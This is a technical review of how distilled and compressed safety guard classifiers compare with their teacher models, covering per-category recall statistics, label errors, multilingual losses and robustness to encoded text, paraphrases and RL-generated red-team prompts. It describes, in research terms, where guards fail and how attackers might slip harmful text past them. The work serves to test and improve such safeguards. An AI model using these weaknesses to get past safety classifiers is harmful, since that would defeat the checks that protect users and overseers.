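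It is useful to compare a student with its teacher both at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and at a matched false-positive rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which studies guards that read a language model's internal activations, counts an attack as having blinded a guard to a category only if recall falls by at least 10 points both at the old threshold and at one reset on calibration data. By the same reasoning, a student that does worse than its teacher at 0.5 but equals it at a matched false-positive rate needs a new threshold, while one that does worse at both has probably lost some ability to recognise the harm.

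*Gate AI* (2026) checks whether one threshold suits every data source by comparing it with the threshold each source would need for a 1% false-positive rate. The same check would work for harm categories if each had enough harmless texts. With 600 harmless texts, for example, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the six with the highest scores.

### How chance creates a worst category

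Suppose a guard's true recall is 80% in all seven of its categories, and the test has 100 harmful items in each. Chance affects which items end up in the test, so the measured recalls will differ. Their standard deviation is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

The lowest of seven independent results is on average about 1.35 standard deviations below the true value, which gives 0.80 − 1.35 × 0.04 ≈ 0.75. The highest is about as far above the true value. The evaluator would therefore expect a "worst category" at about 75% and a gap of about 11 points between the best and worst categories, even if the guard has no weak category.

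| Harmful items per category | Expected lowest recall | Expected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.69 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 400 | 0.77 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 3 |

Adding categories lowers the minimum further. It would be about 0.72 with 23 categories of 100 items each. A guard can therefore look less consistent across categories under a detailed taxonomy than under a coarse one.

The ratio of student to teacher recall is noisier still, because both numbers vary. If both models have a true recall of 80% in every category and their errors are unrelated, the lowest of seven ratios will be about 0.90 on average, which looks like a 10% loss in one category. In practice, a student makes many of the same mistakes as its teacher, which reduces this noise.

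Confidence intervals are the simplest remedy. For a category with 75 of 100 items caught, the usual approximation is:

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.75 ± 0.085

The interval runs from about 67% to 83% and includes the true 80%. But with seven such intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true value is about 30%, and the category that looks worst is a likely place for a miss. Using a 99.3% interval for each category keeps the chance of any miss at 5% or less.

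With very few items, confidence intervals become almost too wide to use. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) reports results for a category with only five items, the unlawful processing of sensitive data. One version of its harm judge caught two of them and another caught all five. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, is 12% to 77% for the first version and 57% to 100% for the second, so even a difference this large could be due to chance.

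A paired test is more sensitive than an unpaired one when both models have judged the same items. McNemar's test uses only the items on which the models disagree, and checks whether those disagreements favor one model more than chance would explain. For example, a teacher might catch 80 of 100 fraud requests and its student 70. If the student missed ten that the teacher caught and caught none that the teacher missed, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 500 times. If the student missed 20 that the teacher caught and caught ten that the teacher missed, the recalls would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in ten times. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a study publishes only recall percentages.

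Pairing leaves fewer items to compare if some models have not judged every item. The matched comparison in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage* has only 73 items in three groups, and one group has only four harmful items.

The remaining remedy addresses the bias from choosing the worst category after seeing the results. The evaluator splits the test items in two, finds the worst category on one half and measures its recall on the other. In the seven-category example, with 50 items per category in each half, the lowest recall on the first half would average about 0.72. The same category would average 0.80 on the second half, because the chance errors that made it lowest on the first half do not affect the second. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen category, but halving the data makes it harder to identify the category that is truly worst.

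### Errors in the labels

Developers sometimes score a student against the teacher's verdicts, which measures how well the student copies the teacher rather than how much harm it catches. Suppose a test has 100 harmful privacy requests, the teacher flags 70, and the student flags 63 of those 70. The student's recall is 90% measured against the teacher, but its real recall is 63%. If the student also flagged ten of the 30 requests that the teacher missed, its real recall would rise to 73%, but the evaluator would count those ten as false positives. This method also can't reveal categories in which the teacher performs poorly, because the teacher's recall is always 100% when measured against its own verdicts.

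Using a different model as the judge avoids this circularity, but the judge may be less accurate in some categories. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checks for this by comparing an automated judge with human labels on 600 chatbot responses and reporting the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates for each harm domain. Without such a check, a category can have the lowest recall only because it has the worst labels. If a tenth of the items labelled as fraud are harmless, a perfect guard will appear to miss a tenth of the fraud.

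Mapping one taxonomy onto another adds a different error. *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) combines existing datasets into a benchmark with 106 detailed categories, projecting the old labels into a shared scheme without collecting new human ones. Its comparison of dataset coverage uses "unknown" for anything that could not be reliably inferred. Many evaluators instead assign such items to the nearest category. If 40 of the 200 items mapped to "harassment" fall outside a guard's policy and the guard passes them all, its recall is 72% even if it catches 90% of the rest.

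This error partly cancels out when the student and the teacher follow the same policy, since both lose the same items.

### Which categories come out worst

The comparison by Harsh and colleagues illustrates both kinds of label error. They used four public datasets, keeping only texts that fit eight safety categories based on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The guards had between 110 million and 20 billion parameters and judged only English prompts.

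| Category | Mean recall, 14 guards | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 4 | EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 98% | 82% | 42% |
| Violence | 71% | 98% | 81% | 19% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89% | 33% | 48% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89% | 30% | 78% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 82% | 57% | 22% |
| Harassment | 54% | 78% | 19% | 90% |
| Profanity | 51% | 76% | 12% | 92% |
| Threats | 43% | 73% | 21% | 44% |

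The ranking of categories by recall may reflect the data as much as the harms. The three categories with the lowest recall draw mainly on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text that the study labelled by Perspective score. All the suicide items, and many of the violent ones, come from BeaverTails, which has human labels. When the study raised the score needed to count as harmful from 0.5 to 0.7, Llama Guard 4's overall recall rose from 33% to 50%, with no change to the guard. The paper presents this as a test of threshold sensitivity, but it changes the definition of harm, not the guards' own thresholds.

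Policy differences explain more of Llama Guard's misses on profanity and harassment than keyword matching, the cause the paper gives. Llama Guard follows the MLCommons hazards, which include no category for either, so most of these misses are consistent with its policy. EthicalEye has the opposite profile, as expected of a toxicity classifier.

The category counts add up to 78,380 although there are only 43,393 harmful texts, so either some texts are counted more than once or the counts include harmless ones. MD-Judge, the best guard for suicide and self-harm, beat Qwen3Guard in that category by three items out of 173. All the harmless texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, so they can't give a meaningful false-positive rate for suicide or health. The study left out fraud, privacy, weapons and cybercrime, so a guard's true worst category may not be among the eight it covered.

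Kang and colleagues covered far more categories, over 400 in eight domains such as finance, law and social media. They extracted about 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents and had language models write texts that break each rule, along with harmless counterparts, more than 100,000 items in all. The same process produced the data for every category, so differences in data source are less of a problem than in the 14-guard comparison. But the labels are accurate only if the language models followed their instructions, and most of the policies are Western.

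On Instagram's rules, the paper reports a mean F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, such as running a fake account. Averaging its detailed table over the 19 guards gives 0.64 and 0.24, which is almost the same gap. Eighteen of the 19 did worse on identity misrepresentation, and the exception was the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, whose answers were no better than guesses. Chance is an unlikely explanation given this agreement and an average of roughly 370 harmful items per Instagram category. Much of the gap probably comes from policy again, since few guards' taxonomies cover platform rules against fake accounts.

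On rules from the EU AI Act, attacks on the five strongest guards succeeded less often in the eight categories of practices that the Act bans, such as subliminal manipulation, than in categories it treats less strictly, such as biased insurance decisions. The attack success rate against WildGuard was close to zero for the banned practices. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because severe harms have clearer meanings and guards receive less robustness training on milder ones. The result comes from one domain, and only from items that all five guards had already caught. If the pattern holds more widely, a guard's least robust category will tend to be a milder harm, and tests that cover only the gravest harms will overestimate the guard's robustness.

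## What small guards keep of their teachers' robustness

Few studies have tested a distilled guard and its own teacher on the same data. The two most detailed are *HarmAug* (Lee et al., 2024) and Meta's paper on its phone-sized Llama Guard (Fedorov et al., 2024). Most later research compares small and large guards from the same family, but the small guard often wasn't distilled from the large one. For example, Meta made the ordinary Llama Guard 3 1B by fine-tuning a small language model on labelled conversations, without a teacher. Such comparisons show how guards of different sizes behave, but not what a guard keeps from its teacher after distillation.

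### A student that outscored its teacher

Lee and colleagues distilled Llama Guard 3 8B into DeBERTa-v3-large, a 435-million-parameter model that processes text but does not generate it. They tested both on four public datasets and averaged the student's results over three training runs. The table gives F1, which depends on the threshold, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds.

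| Dataset | Teacher F1 | Student F1 | Teacher AUPRC | Student AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.724 | 0.887 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.482 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.758 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.736 | 0.772 | 0.836 |

The student's higher average F1 comes entirely from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. Across the other three datasets, the teacher averages 0.782 and the student 0.771.

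The student trained on a separate part of WildGuardMix, where it learned from the dataset's own labels as well as from its teacher. Those labels counted for half of the loss, so if the teacher called a harmful training example safe, the student's target was 0.5 instead of 0. The student could therefore learn to catch some harms that its teacher missed. This and its training on similar data probably explain part of its lead on the WildGuardMix test set.

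On OpenAI Moderation, the student's F1 is 0.082 lower than the teacher's but its AUPRC is only 0.008 lower. It ranks texts by harmfulness almost as well as the teacher does, so a better threshold would probably recover most of the lost F1. On HarmBench both measures fall by about 0.02, which looks more like a small loss of ability. (The paper's text credits the student with the highest AUPRC on OpenAI Moderation, but its table puts the teacher slightly ahead.)

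Lee and colleagues also trained the student without their 100,000 synthetic prompts. Adding the prompts raised AUPRC from 0.787 to 0.879 on OpenAI Moderation and from 0.684 to 0.755 on ToxicChat. It made almost no difference on HarmBench, and AUPRC fell from 0.834 to 0.827 on WildGuardMix, the source of the original training data. More varied training prompts therefore greatly improved the student's performance on two of the three unfamiliar datasets.

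### Smaller students lose more on some data than on others

Lee and colleagues repeated the distillation with three smaller versions of DeBERTa. The table gives the F1 of each.

| Student size | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 million | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 184 million | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 142 million | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
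| 71 million | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Going from the largest student to the smallest lowers the score by 0.20 on ToxicChat but only 0.04 on HarmBench. A developer who tested only on HarmBench would think the smallest student is nearly as good as the largest. Poorly placed thresholds explain part of the difference, since the drops in AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, are 0.13 and 0.05. The models also shrink more than their total sizes suggest, because much of a small DeBERTa is a table that stores its vocabulary. The network that processes the text shrinks from 304 million parameters to 22 million.

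A student's score depends on more than its size. The DeBERTa student, with 184 million parameters, averaged 0.709, and two larger students scored lower. One built on BERT-large, an older model with 335 million parameters, averaged 0.686, and one built on Qwen2, a model that generates text, averaged 0.691 with 494 million parameters.

Alibaba's guards show a similar pattern, although its small guards are not copies of its largest one. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the company's Qwen team had several large language models vote on labels for the training data. The team split the data in two and used models trained on each half to correct the labels in the other, with a 32-billion-parameter model as teacher. It then fine-tuned guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists the same 1.19 million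 training samples for all three. The guards therefore share a source of labels and differ mainly in the size of the underlying model.

On seven sets of English prompts, the three guards averaged F1 scores of 88.1, 89.3 and 90.0 out of 100, from smallest to largest. These averages are inflated because the team counted the "controversial" label as safe or unsafe on each dataset depending on which gave the higher score. If controversial texts count as unsafe on all seven datasets, the smallest and largest guards average 84.7 and 86.2. If they count as safe, the averages are 84.6 and 86.3. In both cases, the smallest guard scores less than two points below the largest, with a thirteenth of its parameters.

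Most of the loss is again on the same two datasets. With the team's chosen settings, the smallest guard scores 5.1 points lower than the largest on ToxicChat and 3.7 points lower on OpenAI Moderation, but at most 1.3 points lower on any of the other five. Real users' messages may be harder to judge than requests written for a test. Some of the other datasets are also too easy to show differences between the guards, as even the smallest scores 98.7 on HarmBench. But the datasets also contain different mixtures of harms. A small guard that had trouble with one kind of harm would lose the most points on the dataset with the most examples of it, and results by dataset can't distinguish this from the other explanations.

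### Uneven losses between languages

Fedorov and colleagues tested the phone-sized Llama Guard in nine languages on Meta's internal data. The table compares it with Llama Guard 3 8B.

| Language | F1, 8B | F1, phone-sized | False-positive rate, 8B | False-positive rate, phone-sized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 | 0.904 | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.943 | 0.873 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.877 | 0.847 | 3.2% | 13.5% |
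| Italian | 0.873 | 0.897 | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.875 | 0.855 | 2.3% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.860 | 0.844 | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.871 | 0.782 | 5.0% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.890 | 0.825 | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.915 | 0.833 | 4.8% | 12.1% |

F1 falls by 0.043 on average, but it falls by 0.089 in Hindi and rises by 0.024 in Italian. The false-positive rate rises in every language, from an average of 4.0% to 10.6%. Since F1 and false positives both rise in Italian, the small guard must also catch more harmful text in that language. It seems to flag text more readily than the 8B guard, at least in Italian, so comparing the two at matched false-positive rates could change the ranking of losses.

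The paper's introduction gives the teacher as Llama Guard 2 8B, but its section on distillation gives it as Llama Guard 3 8B. If the introduction is right, the table does not compare a student with its teacher. Pruning and 4-bit quantization may also have caused some of the losses. In the only result that isolates the effect of distillation, Fedorov and colleagues found that it raised F1 on their internal test data by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning.

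Their comparison with the larger, undistilled Llama Guard 3 1B is also less favourable than they suggest. They report that the compressed guard equals or beats it in five of the eight languages other than English. Their table shows this in only four, unless the compressed guard's 0.847 in German counts as a tie with the larger model's 0.851. In French, the compressed guard scores 0.873 and the undistilled one 0.939.

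Meta's paper reports no results by harm category, though these should have been easy to produce because its test data follows the MLCommons hazards. It also reports no results under attack, although it warns that attacks might bypass the guard.

A more recent pair of guards has similarly uneven losses across languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an average multilingual score of 88.4 for its 8-billion-parameter guard and 83.6 for the 0.6-billion-parameter guard distilled from it. The smaller guard loses 1.6 points in French and 8.0 in Japanese. French was one of the worst languages for Meta's compressed guard, so which languages are weak seems to depend on the guards and their training data.

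In the same table, Qwen3Guard's score falls from 87.1 at 8 billion parameters to 82.6 at 0.6 billion when "controversial" counts as safe. This 4.5-point drop is close to YuFeng-XGuard's 4.8, although the small Qwen3Guard was not distilled from a larger guard. When "controversial" counts as unsafe, the smallest Qwen3Guard scores a point higher than the largest. Whether a small guard scores clearly worse than a large one can therefore depend on how a developer counts one label.

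### New prompts and new sources

In Young's test of ten guards on public and newly written prompts, Llama Guard 3 1B had an overall accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 48.4% for the 8B version. The smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma was also more accurate, scoring 62.4% with 2 billion parameters, compared with 54.7% for the version with 9 billion. Young suggests that small guards may generalise better because they are less prone to overfitting, or memorising patterns in their training data.

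Accuracy is hard to compare across the two sets because the public set had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set had 135 harmful and only 10 harmless. A guard that rarely flags anything scores well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy would drop on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both. The recall estimates below, calculated for each set from Young's totals, assume that each guard did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall. If a guard did worse on those ten, its recall on the new set would be up to 7 points higher.

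| Guard | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 33% | 25% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% | 30% | 9% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy drops by 26 points between the two sets, but its recall on these attacks is poor in both and hardly changes. The 1B version has higher recall, but also a false-positive rate of 36%. Subtracting that rate from its overall recall gives a Youden's J of 22 points, against 19 for the 8B version, so the two are about equally good at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The 1B version also detected more of the attacks that present a harmful request as corporate business than any of the other nine guards, but the 25% it detected is below the 36% of harmless prompts it flags.

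ShieldGemma 2B beats the 9B version on public prompts, at a similar false-positive rate. On new prompts the advantage disappears, which is the opposite of what Young's explanation predicts. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy also ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates for the instructions around a prompt, so the ranking of sizes within this family could depend on which template the evaluator picked.

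Qwen3Guard's drop is far too large to come from the mix of prompts. A student of such a teacher could match it closely on public prompts and still detect few new attacks, even if it lost nothing in distillation.

Prem's company report *MiniGuard-v0.1* shows that a student model can look almost perfect on a benchmark and do worse elsewhere. Prem trained a 0.6-billion-parameter guard and compared it with NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard. The table gives the small guard's macro F1 as a percentage of Nemotron's.

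| Version of the small guard | Benchmark | Production data |
|---|---|---|
| After distillation | 98.8% | 85.6% |
| After adding targeted examples | 99.6% | 87.2% |
| After averaging three saved versions | 99.4% | 92.3% |
| After 8-bit quantization | 99.6% | 91.1% |

Distillation alone left the guard about 1% behind its teacher on the benchmark, which comes from the same dataset as most of the training examples, and 14% behind on production data, which was new to the guard. Prem closed part of the gap on production data by adding about 1,200 synthetic examples and averaging the parameters of three versions saved during training. But Prem had designed those examples after studying failures on production data, so the improved results may not carry over to a new source.

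The report's main text describes training on Nemotron's reasoning, but its appendix names OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b as the model that wrote the reasoning, so it is unclear which model was the teacher. The report's clearest evidence for distillation is a comparison on the benchmark, where ordinary fine-tuning gave a macro F1 of 85.0 and training on the teacher's reasoning gave 88.6. Prem did not publish that comparison for production data, so readers can't tell whether distillation also helped there. It also did not publish results by harm category or under attack.

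### Encoded text and further training

Lee and colleagues also compared their student with its teacher under attack. Both models detected most prompts from several automated jailbreak methods but failed on harmful conversations written in a character code, with AUPRC below 0.5. They may have failed only because neither had trained on encoded text, so the student didn't necessarily learn the weakness from its teacher.

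They then trained both guards for another 200 steps on encoded examples, mixing in ordinary ones to preserve the guards' existing abilities. The student's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on encoded text and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix, while the teacher continued to perform poorly. Training the student also took half as long, so the developer of a small guard can respond faster to a new attack.

However, the test used only 25 harmful conversations, all encoded the same way. A guard might do well on it by flagging anything encoded, without detecting the harm itself. Lee and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both guards, which may have suited the smaller one better.

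In another experiment in the same paper, Lee and colleagues trained a language model to write prompts that would draw harmful replies from a chatbot, rewarding it according to a guard's harmfulness score. This was a harder test of the student, because such training tends to exploit any flaw in the guard. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, then scored 1,024 of the resulting prompts. When the student supplied the reward, the prompts scored 0.83 during training and 0.82 from the teacher. When either of two older toxicity classifiers supplied it, they scored 0.84 during training and 0.00 from the teacher.

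The student's classifications therefore agreed with its teacher's even on prompts selected for high harm scores from the student. But the language model was searching for text that the student would classify as harmful, so the experiment could only reveal false alarms. An attacker searches for harmful text that a guard will classify as safe, and a student could make many errors of this kind that the experiment would not detect.

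### Reworded replies

Pinneri and Louizos ran their paraphrase test on a large and a small version of each of three guards. The table gives the share of replies confidently judged unsafe for which at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict.

| Guard | Ordinary paraphrases | Unfamiliar styles | Unfamiliar styles, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 58% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 85% | 27% |
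| Granite Guardian 8B | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 36% | 27% | 17% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 42% | 18% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 55% | 25% |

The small version reverses its verdict more often in two of the three families on ordinary paraphrases, and in all three on unfamiliar styles. These rates seem to be based on few replies. For instance, the published rates of 35.71% and 53.12% match 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32. The differences between sizes are therefore suggestive at best, particularly since each guard's own scores determined which replies counted as confidently unsafe.

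Extra training to give every paraphrase the same score made more difference than model size did. After this training, Llama Guard 3 1B reversed its verdicts on unfamiliar styles less often than the 8B version. Its accuracy on a separate set of labelled replies also rose, from 68.7% to 72.0%. This fits the result on encoded text, where a small guard also gained more than a large one from a little targeted training. A student's weakness against some rewording may be due more to a lack of suitable training examples than to limited capacity.

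Pinneri and Louizos took their replies from ToxiGen, a dataset of hate speech. Their results may not apply to fraud or self-harm, where the harmful part of a reply may be a set of instructions rather than an attitude towards a group.

### A student of an adversarially trained teacher

The guards described so far were mostly built for accuracy, with robustness as a possible side effect. Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) at Apple made robustness an explicit goal in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*. Their guard, ADRAG, retrieves labelled examples similar to each new prompt and takes them as input along with the prompt. These examples can supply information that a small model lacks. For example, a guard without the information that "I Deserve to Bleed" is a song title might flag a request for similar music as self-harm.

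Looking up examples creates a new weakness, because a misleading example can cause an error. The sentence "I don't like the black color" might bring up a racist sentence with similar words, and the guard might then flag the harmless one. Guo and colleagues therefore used adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs altered to make it err. They altered the examples by generating contradictory ones, changing the search method, admitting less relevant matches and introducing small errors into the text. The teacher's loss combines its errors with good and altered examples:

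Total loss = loss with good examples + λ · loss with altered examples

A higher λ gives more weight to staying correct when the examples are bad. Guo and colleagues then distilled the teacher into a 149-million-parameter student. In different passes through the data, they trained the teacher alone, both models together, or mainly the student. After deployment, operators can add new examples to the collection without retraining the student.

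Guo and colleagues report that the student reached 98.5% of WildGuard's performance across ten safety benchmarks and beat Llama Guard 3 8B by 9.5% on data unlike its training data. Neither guard was the student's teacher, so neither figure measures how much of its teacher's robustness the student kept. The student also still has access to labelled examples during testing, and some of its performance comes from those rather than its parameters.

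The design could still help with weak harm categories. If a student missed many requests about fraud, its operator could add fraud examples to the collection the same day. The new examples would not help if a request were disguised so that the guard could not find them. The alterations used in training mostly imitate a noisy search system rather than a determined attacker.

### Distilled and quantized chat models

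Studies of chat models provide indirect evidence about what small models lose. They measure how often a chat model complies with harmful requests, while a guard only has to label those requests.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three chat models safer by training them on the replies of a safer one. They collected about 28,000 replies to harmful prompts in ten languages from OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from each student model.

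| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

All three students got worse, although the change for Llama was too small to rule out chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest several causes, including that the training made the students forget some of their earlier safety training, and that about a third of the teacher's replies were nuanced answers to borderline prompts rather than plain refusals. Removing those replies reduced the damage and in some cases made the students safer than before.

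The clearest lesson for guards is that a safe teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student, even when the student is trained on the teacher's good answers. The loss of safety may come from fine-tuning in general, since earlier work cited in the paper found that training on harmless data can also weaken a chat model's refusals. The risk is greater for developers who retrain an existing guard to copy another one than for those who distil into a model with no safety training, because that model has less safety to lose.

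Quantization can also weaken some abilities more than others. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compressed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model from 16 bits to 4 and tested it on 300 prompts per task. Its score for following instructions fell only from 83.3% to 82.3%, but its compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, and with other unsafe requests from 14.7% to 19.0%. With so few prompts, chance could explain the last increase, and a different 4-bit method reduced compliance with those other unsafe requests to 11.0%. The researchers also found that an attacker can search for inputs that work better against the compressed model than the original.

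A 1.7-billion-parameter version degraded more. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits, but 42% of its responses were so repetitive that they counted as incoherent, so some of the apparent loss of safety was a general loss of the ability to write coherently.

Guards may be less vulnerable to this kind of damage. On multiple-choice questions, the 4-bit version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored between 5.4 points lower and 0.4 points higher than the original. Agnihotri and colleagues saw no clear difference in these changes between general knowledge and topics such as bias and ethics. Choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", as a guard does, is more like answering those questions than writing a reply. The results on chat models are therefore a good reason to test a compressed guard separately, but they don't reliably predict how much its performance will drop.

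### What students keep on average, and what nobody has measured

On standard tests, a distilled guard usually keeps most of its teacher's average performance. The largest average drop among the student-teacher pairs above is about six points, for the 71-million-parameter DeBERTa. Students can surpass their teachers when they also train on good labels from other sources. The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Prem's guard lost far more on new data than on its benchmark. Only Lee and colleagues directly compared a student with its teacher against deliberate disguise, and the two succeeded and failed on the same broad types of attack.

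Lee and colleagues, Fedorov and colleagues, and Prem compare their guards by dataset or language, not by harm category. Cruz Filho and colleagues scored their students in seven categories, but measuring robustness by category requires disguised versions of the prompts in each one. The guards being compared would also have to judge the same prompts at matched false-positive rates, because almost every comparison above mixes differences in the guards' ability with differences in how readily they flag prompts.

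The evidence also lacks a control. To find out whether distillation passes on robustness, a developer would need to train the same small model with and without the teacher's labels, then attack both versions. Fedorov and colleagues trained such a pair and found a gain of 1.3 points on ordinary data. Prem did the same and found a gain of 3.6 points. Neither published results for the same pair under attack.

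The missing test would not be especially large. Suppose a teacher has 80% recall on disguised prompts in some category, its student has 70%, and the two disagree on a fifth of the prompts. A paired test would need about 155 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing 12 hazards with each of five types of disguise would take about 9,300 prompts, or somewhat more with a correction for making 60 comparisons. Kang and colleagues have already built a benchmark more than ten times that size.

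## Distilled guards compared category by category

Cruz Filho and colleagues published scores by harm category in August 2026 for Llama Guard 3 8B and three students distilled from it. Each student's average score was about 90% of the teacher's, but the largest drop was on self-harm for one student and on harmful advice for the other two.

### Six students and an independent test

Llama Guard 3 8B took about eight hours to label roughly 97,000 prompts on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Cruz Filho and colleagues trained six students on labels of this kind. The simplest has no neural network and classifies a prompt by the short sequences of words and letters in it. TextCNN and BiLSTM are neural networks with about 4 million parameters each, trained from scratch. MiniLM (22 million parameters) and DistilBERT (66 million) had already been trained on general text. The largest student, Qwen2.5,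 is a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that generates its verdict as text.

The harmful prompts among the 6,361 in the test set come from existing safety benchmarks. The researchers converted those benchmarks' categories into their own seven, but did not check the converted labels against human judgement. The teacher labelled none of the test prompts, so a student can outscore its teacher where the teacher is wrong.

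Most of the results concern two parts of the test, a set of 1,176 AILuminate prompts and a "stress" set of 3,000 prompts from ALERT, a benchmark of adversarially phrased requests. The 600 harmless prompts, many of which superficially resemble violations, form a separate set, so F1 on the AILuminate and stress sets does not reflect false alarms on harmless text. A model loses precision on those two sets only when it gives a harmful prompt the wrong category.

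### What each student kept

The table gives F1 on the AILuminate prompts. The percentages are each student's retention, meaning its score divided by the teacher's.

| Category | Test prompts | Teacher, 8B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | DistilBERT, 66M | MiniLM, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 (90%) | 0.703 (91%) | 0.668 (86%) |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 (90%) | 0.482 (94%) | 0.480 (94%) |
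| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 (86%) | 0.646 (88%) | 0.664 (90%) |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 (79%) | 0.671 (98%) | 0.663 (97%) |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 (107%) | 0.366 (94%) | 0.424 (109%) |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 (101%) | 0.309 (74%) | 0.294 (71%) |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 (92%) | 0.323 (84%) | 0.296 (77%) |
| Mean of the seven | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.503 (90%) | 0.500 (90%) | 0.499 (90%) |

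These students have similar mean scores but differ considerably by category. DistilBERT and MiniLM nearly match the teacher on self-harm but score more than a quarter lower than it on harmful advice. Qwen2.5 matches the teacher on harmful advice but scores a fifth lower on self-harm.

Illicit acts is the lowest-scoring category for both the teacher (0.384) and Qwen2.5 (0.354). The self-harm score drops much further between the two models but stays above the illicit acts score, so comparing only each model's lowest category score would miss that loss.

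Qwen2.5 is more than seven times as large as DistilBERT but does worse on self-harm, so size can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5 also flags the fewest prompts of the three, so a high threshold for flagging may be lowering its self-harm recall. Another possible cause is that Qwen2.5 generates its verdict as text, so it has no separate output for each category to which the extra weight for rare categories could apply.

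Two students scored higher than the teacher on sensitive information. The researchers had corrected the teacher's labels on prompts containing personal data, so this is one of the few areas where the students had better labels than the teacher's own. But DistilBERT trained with the same correction and scored lower than the teacher, so the gains may be due to chance.

Chance could also account for some of the losses. On 76 prompts, a recall of 30% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the harmful-advice gaps in F1 are 0.107 and 0.122. The agreement between DistilBERT and MiniLM is only weak evidence against chance, because both models learned from the same teacher and classified the same 76 prompts. The paper gives no confidence intervals by category.

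*SHIELD* (2026) distils a large language model into a small one that finds personal details in clinical notes. The student's mean recall was 0.81, against 0.90 for the teacher, and its recall was lower in nearly every category. In the "web" category it was 0.15 lower, but with only 82 examples, that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of categories tested.

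### Adversarial prompts and false alarms

The next table gives mean F1 on the stress set and the false-positive rate on the 600 harmless prompts. The 95% intervals come from recomputing each score on 1,000 random resamples of the test prompts. For comparison, the table also includes Llama Guard 3 1B, which is not a student of the 8B model.

| Model | Stress F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
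| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
| DistilBERT | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
| MiniLM | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
| Word and letter counts | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |
| BiLSTM | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) |
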